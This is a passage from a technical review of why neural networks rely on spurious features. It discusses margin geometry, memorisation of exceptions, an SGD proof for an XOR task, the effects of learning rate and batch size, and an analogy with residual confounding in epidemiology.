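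Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify the exceptions by shape alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. In the table, r is 1/m. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that in their easy tasks, the weight on a spurious feature coded this way lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. The weight therefore can't be positive when r = 1, and it is at least close to 1 when r is very small.

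Even without this skew, training has to stop at some point. Take the first row of the table, with every c equal to 1 or −1 and the background right for 95% of the animals. At the start, all examples pull on the weights equally. The average pull is 1 on the shape weight and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 on the background weight. With an exponential loss, which behaves much like the usual one, the background weight rises to

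½ ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 1.47

and stays there, because the typical animals and the exceptions now pull equally hard in opposite directions. The background matters less over time only because the shape weight keeps growing, and that growth is logarithmic. If training time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate (the step size), the shape weight is about 6.1 at time 1,000 and 13.0 at time 1,000,000. Training a thousand times longer only halves the relative weight of the background.

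Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. To isolate it in neural networks, they copied the typical examples until these outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Copying adds no harder cases, so it does not change the geometry, yet the networks relied more on the spurious feature.

### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can also fit the exceptions to a spurious correlation one by one. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. They weighted the examples so that each group, a combination of hair colour and gender, counted equally. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training data and 25.6% on the test data. The widest networks made no training errors, but their worst-group test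 error was above 60%.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend to learn solutions that require little memorising. A model that relies on gender has to memorise only the exceptions, such as blond men, while one that relies on a noisy core feature has to memorise every example where noise makes that feature indicate the wrong label, which may be many more. But their mathematical analysis assumes a noisy core feature, so it doesn't cover the case where the core feature is perfect.

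Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. Each had a core feature that always equaled the label, a shortcut feature that agreed with the label in 90% of the examples, and 298 features of random noise. The core feature took the values 1 and −1, while the shortcut took 10 and −10. The model classified all the training examples correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples, where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

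A rough calculation with fewer exceptions and more noise shows why using the core feature can be more demanding. Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples are exceptions and there are 500 noise columns, each with a variance of 1.

- **Core feature only.** A margin of 1 needs a weight of 1, so the sum of squares is 1.
- **Shortcut and noise.** A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives 990 examples a margin of 1 and the exceptions a margin of −1. Adding each exception's own noise pattern to the weights, multiplied by 2/500, raises its margin by about 2. This adds about 0.008 to the sum of squares per exception, for a total of 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09.

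In practice, the second solution needs somewhat larger weights because the noise weights also disturb the other examples, but its weights are still far smaller than the first solution's. A new exception has different noise, so the memorised patterns don't help and the model usually gets it wrong.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained models on similar data with and without noise. The models first relied on the spurious feature in both cases. Without noise, the model could fit the exceptions to that feature only by learning the core feature, and it then generalised well. With noise, the model memorised the exceptions, so it no longer needed to learn the core feature to fit the training data.

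Memorising also limits the weighting methods described in the previous section. Once a linear model can fit every example, changing the examples' positive weights does not change the maximum-margin classifier, but discarding typical examples does. When Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the celebrity photographs, so that all four groups were the same size, a large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1%.

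*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation in a standard image network trained on Waterbirds.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |

Accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points between training and test for the exceptions, such as landbirds on water, and by about 1 point or less for the typical pictures. Switching off two of the network's neurons changed training accuracy on a group of exceptions by up to 12 points but left test accuracy on that group fairly stable, which suggests that the neurons stored particular pictures. But the network got about half of the landbirds on water wrong even in training, so it had not memorised most of the exceptions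 it later failed on. Memorising explains only a small part of the difference in accuracy between the groups in this network.

### Would equal margins help?

Puli and colleagues propose losses that stop decreasing once an example's margin is large enough, which pushes all examples towards the same margin. In their linear task, a classifier that gives every example the same margin cannot depend on the shortcut if there are fewer input dimensions than examples. On Waterbirds, four such losses raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%.

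The theorem depends on the core feature being equally strong in every example. In the last row of the small example, the hardest cow on grass and the hardest cow on sand both already have a margin of 1, but the classifier still puts half its weight on the background.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, also conclude that large margins can't be the only cause. They analysed a linear network trained with the squared error on clusters of examples. In the simplest case, the cluster centres are at right angles and at a distance of 1 from the origin. The weight on the direction of a cluster that makes up a share π of the data is then

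π / (v + π)

in absolute value, where v is the variance within clusters. With v = 0.05, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.90 and one with 2.5% gets 0.33. With v = 0.001, the weights are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.96. The squared error doesn't reward ever larger margins, so this preference for the common pattern must come from the spread of the examples and the sizes of the clusters.

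### A proof for the XOR problem

Most of these results concern linear models. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a result for a two-layer neural network, with both layers trained by standard stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a small batch of examples at a time.

An input is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). These two numbers determine the label, but the network has to combine them because neither helps to predict it alone. The third number is a simpler but imperfect shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are random.

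An earlier proof showed that such a network can learn XOR when there is no shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that with the shortcut, the network's accuracy after a comparable number of steps approaches 100% on typical examples and 0% on the exceptions as d grows. The theorem requires small initial weights, a small learning rate, a wide enough network and large batches. It also requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so exceptions must become rarer as the inputs get longer.

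In the first of two main stages of training, the weights on the shortcut and on the XOR pattern both grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a large head start because it is associated with the label by itself. The network soon classifies the typical examples correctly by wide margins. Their losses become so small that they contribute almost nothing to further learning, and the exceptions are too rare to make up for this. The weights on the XOR pattern therefore hardly grow in the second stage. Memorising cannot explain the result, because every batch contains new examples.

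If λ stays fixed, the network can recover. In simulations with 100 numbers per input, the network eventually learned XOR when exceptions were common enough, though some neurons kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed an idealised single neuron, in which the XOR weight overtakes the shortcut weight at time

ln(√g / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)g), where g = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

and w₀ is the initial XOR weight. With w₀ = 0.01, this is about 13 when 10% of the examples are exceptions, 59 when 1% are and 404 when 0.1% are.

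### Learning rates and batches

The theorem does not cover large learning rates, which seem to help. Barsbey and colleagues trained several kinds of network, mostly on tasks with a perfect core feature, and found that larger learning rates reduced reliance on the spurious feature. They argue that large steps quickly make the network overconfident. Suppose a network relies on a shortcut that fails on 5% of the examples. If its margins are −1 on these exceptions and 1 on the other examples, the exceptions account for 18% of the total loss. If the margins are −5 and 5, they account for 98%, so training works mainly on correcting them. Consistent with this explanation, the networks that did best on balanced test data were those in which the exceptions' share of the loss had peaked highest.

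Smaller batches may help too. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) found that smaller batches reduced reliance on colour in a digit task, while adding random noise to the pictures increased it. Its theory predicts that training on the full dataset at every step favours the shortcut and that small batches favour the core feature. The theory assumes that separate parts of the network already handle the two features, so it doesn't explain how those parts arise.

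### Is there a counterpart in epidemiology?

The closest counterpart in causal inference is a study that measures the right confounder but adjusts for it incorrectly. Suppose an exposure has no effect, and the risk of disease is 20% among young and old people but 10% among the middle-aged. Each age group has 100 people, and 60 of the young, 20 of the middle-aged and 60 of the old are exposed. The risk is then 18.6% among the exposed and 15% among the unexposed. Comparing people of the same age removes the difference. A regression that assumes risk changes linearly with age leaves the full 3.6-point difference, because the best-fitting line is flat.

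This is residual confounding due to a misspecified model. As with the cows and camels, the data contain enough information for the method to give the irrelevant variable a weight of zero, but it doesn't. The core feature corresponds to the measured confounder, and the spurious feature to the harmless exposure.

Residual confounding can also come from a badly measured confounder, as when an analyst adjusts for carrying a lighter because nobody recorded smoking. A machine learning task with a noisy core feature is similar. In both cases the data lack the information needed to remove the association, so a model's reliance on the spurious feature isn't a fault of the learning procedure.

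Penalised regression is closer to what happens in training. It minimises the squared error plus a constant k times the sum of squared weights. Suppose the confounder and the exposure each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome equals the confounder exactly, so the exposure has no effect. Without a penalty, the weights are 1 for the confounder and 0 for the exposure. With k = 0.5 they are 0.48 and 0.31, because splitting the weight between two correlated variables lowers the sum of squares. The analyst would report an effect of 0.31 for an exposure that has none, despite having measured the only confounder perfectly. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses regularised linear regression to study spurious correlations in large non-linear models, which supports the comparison.

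The comparison with the straight line for age is weaker. No straight line fits the true risks, so the analyst's model can't give the right answer however much data there is. The usual remedy is a more flexible model. In the linear and XOR tasks, the model could have learned the right rule, which would have made no errors, but training led to a different one. Adding flexibility can then make the problem worse, as it did when Sagawa and colleagues widened their networks. The geometric skew is closer to chance imbalance in a small trial, because it depends on which exceptions happened to enter the training data.
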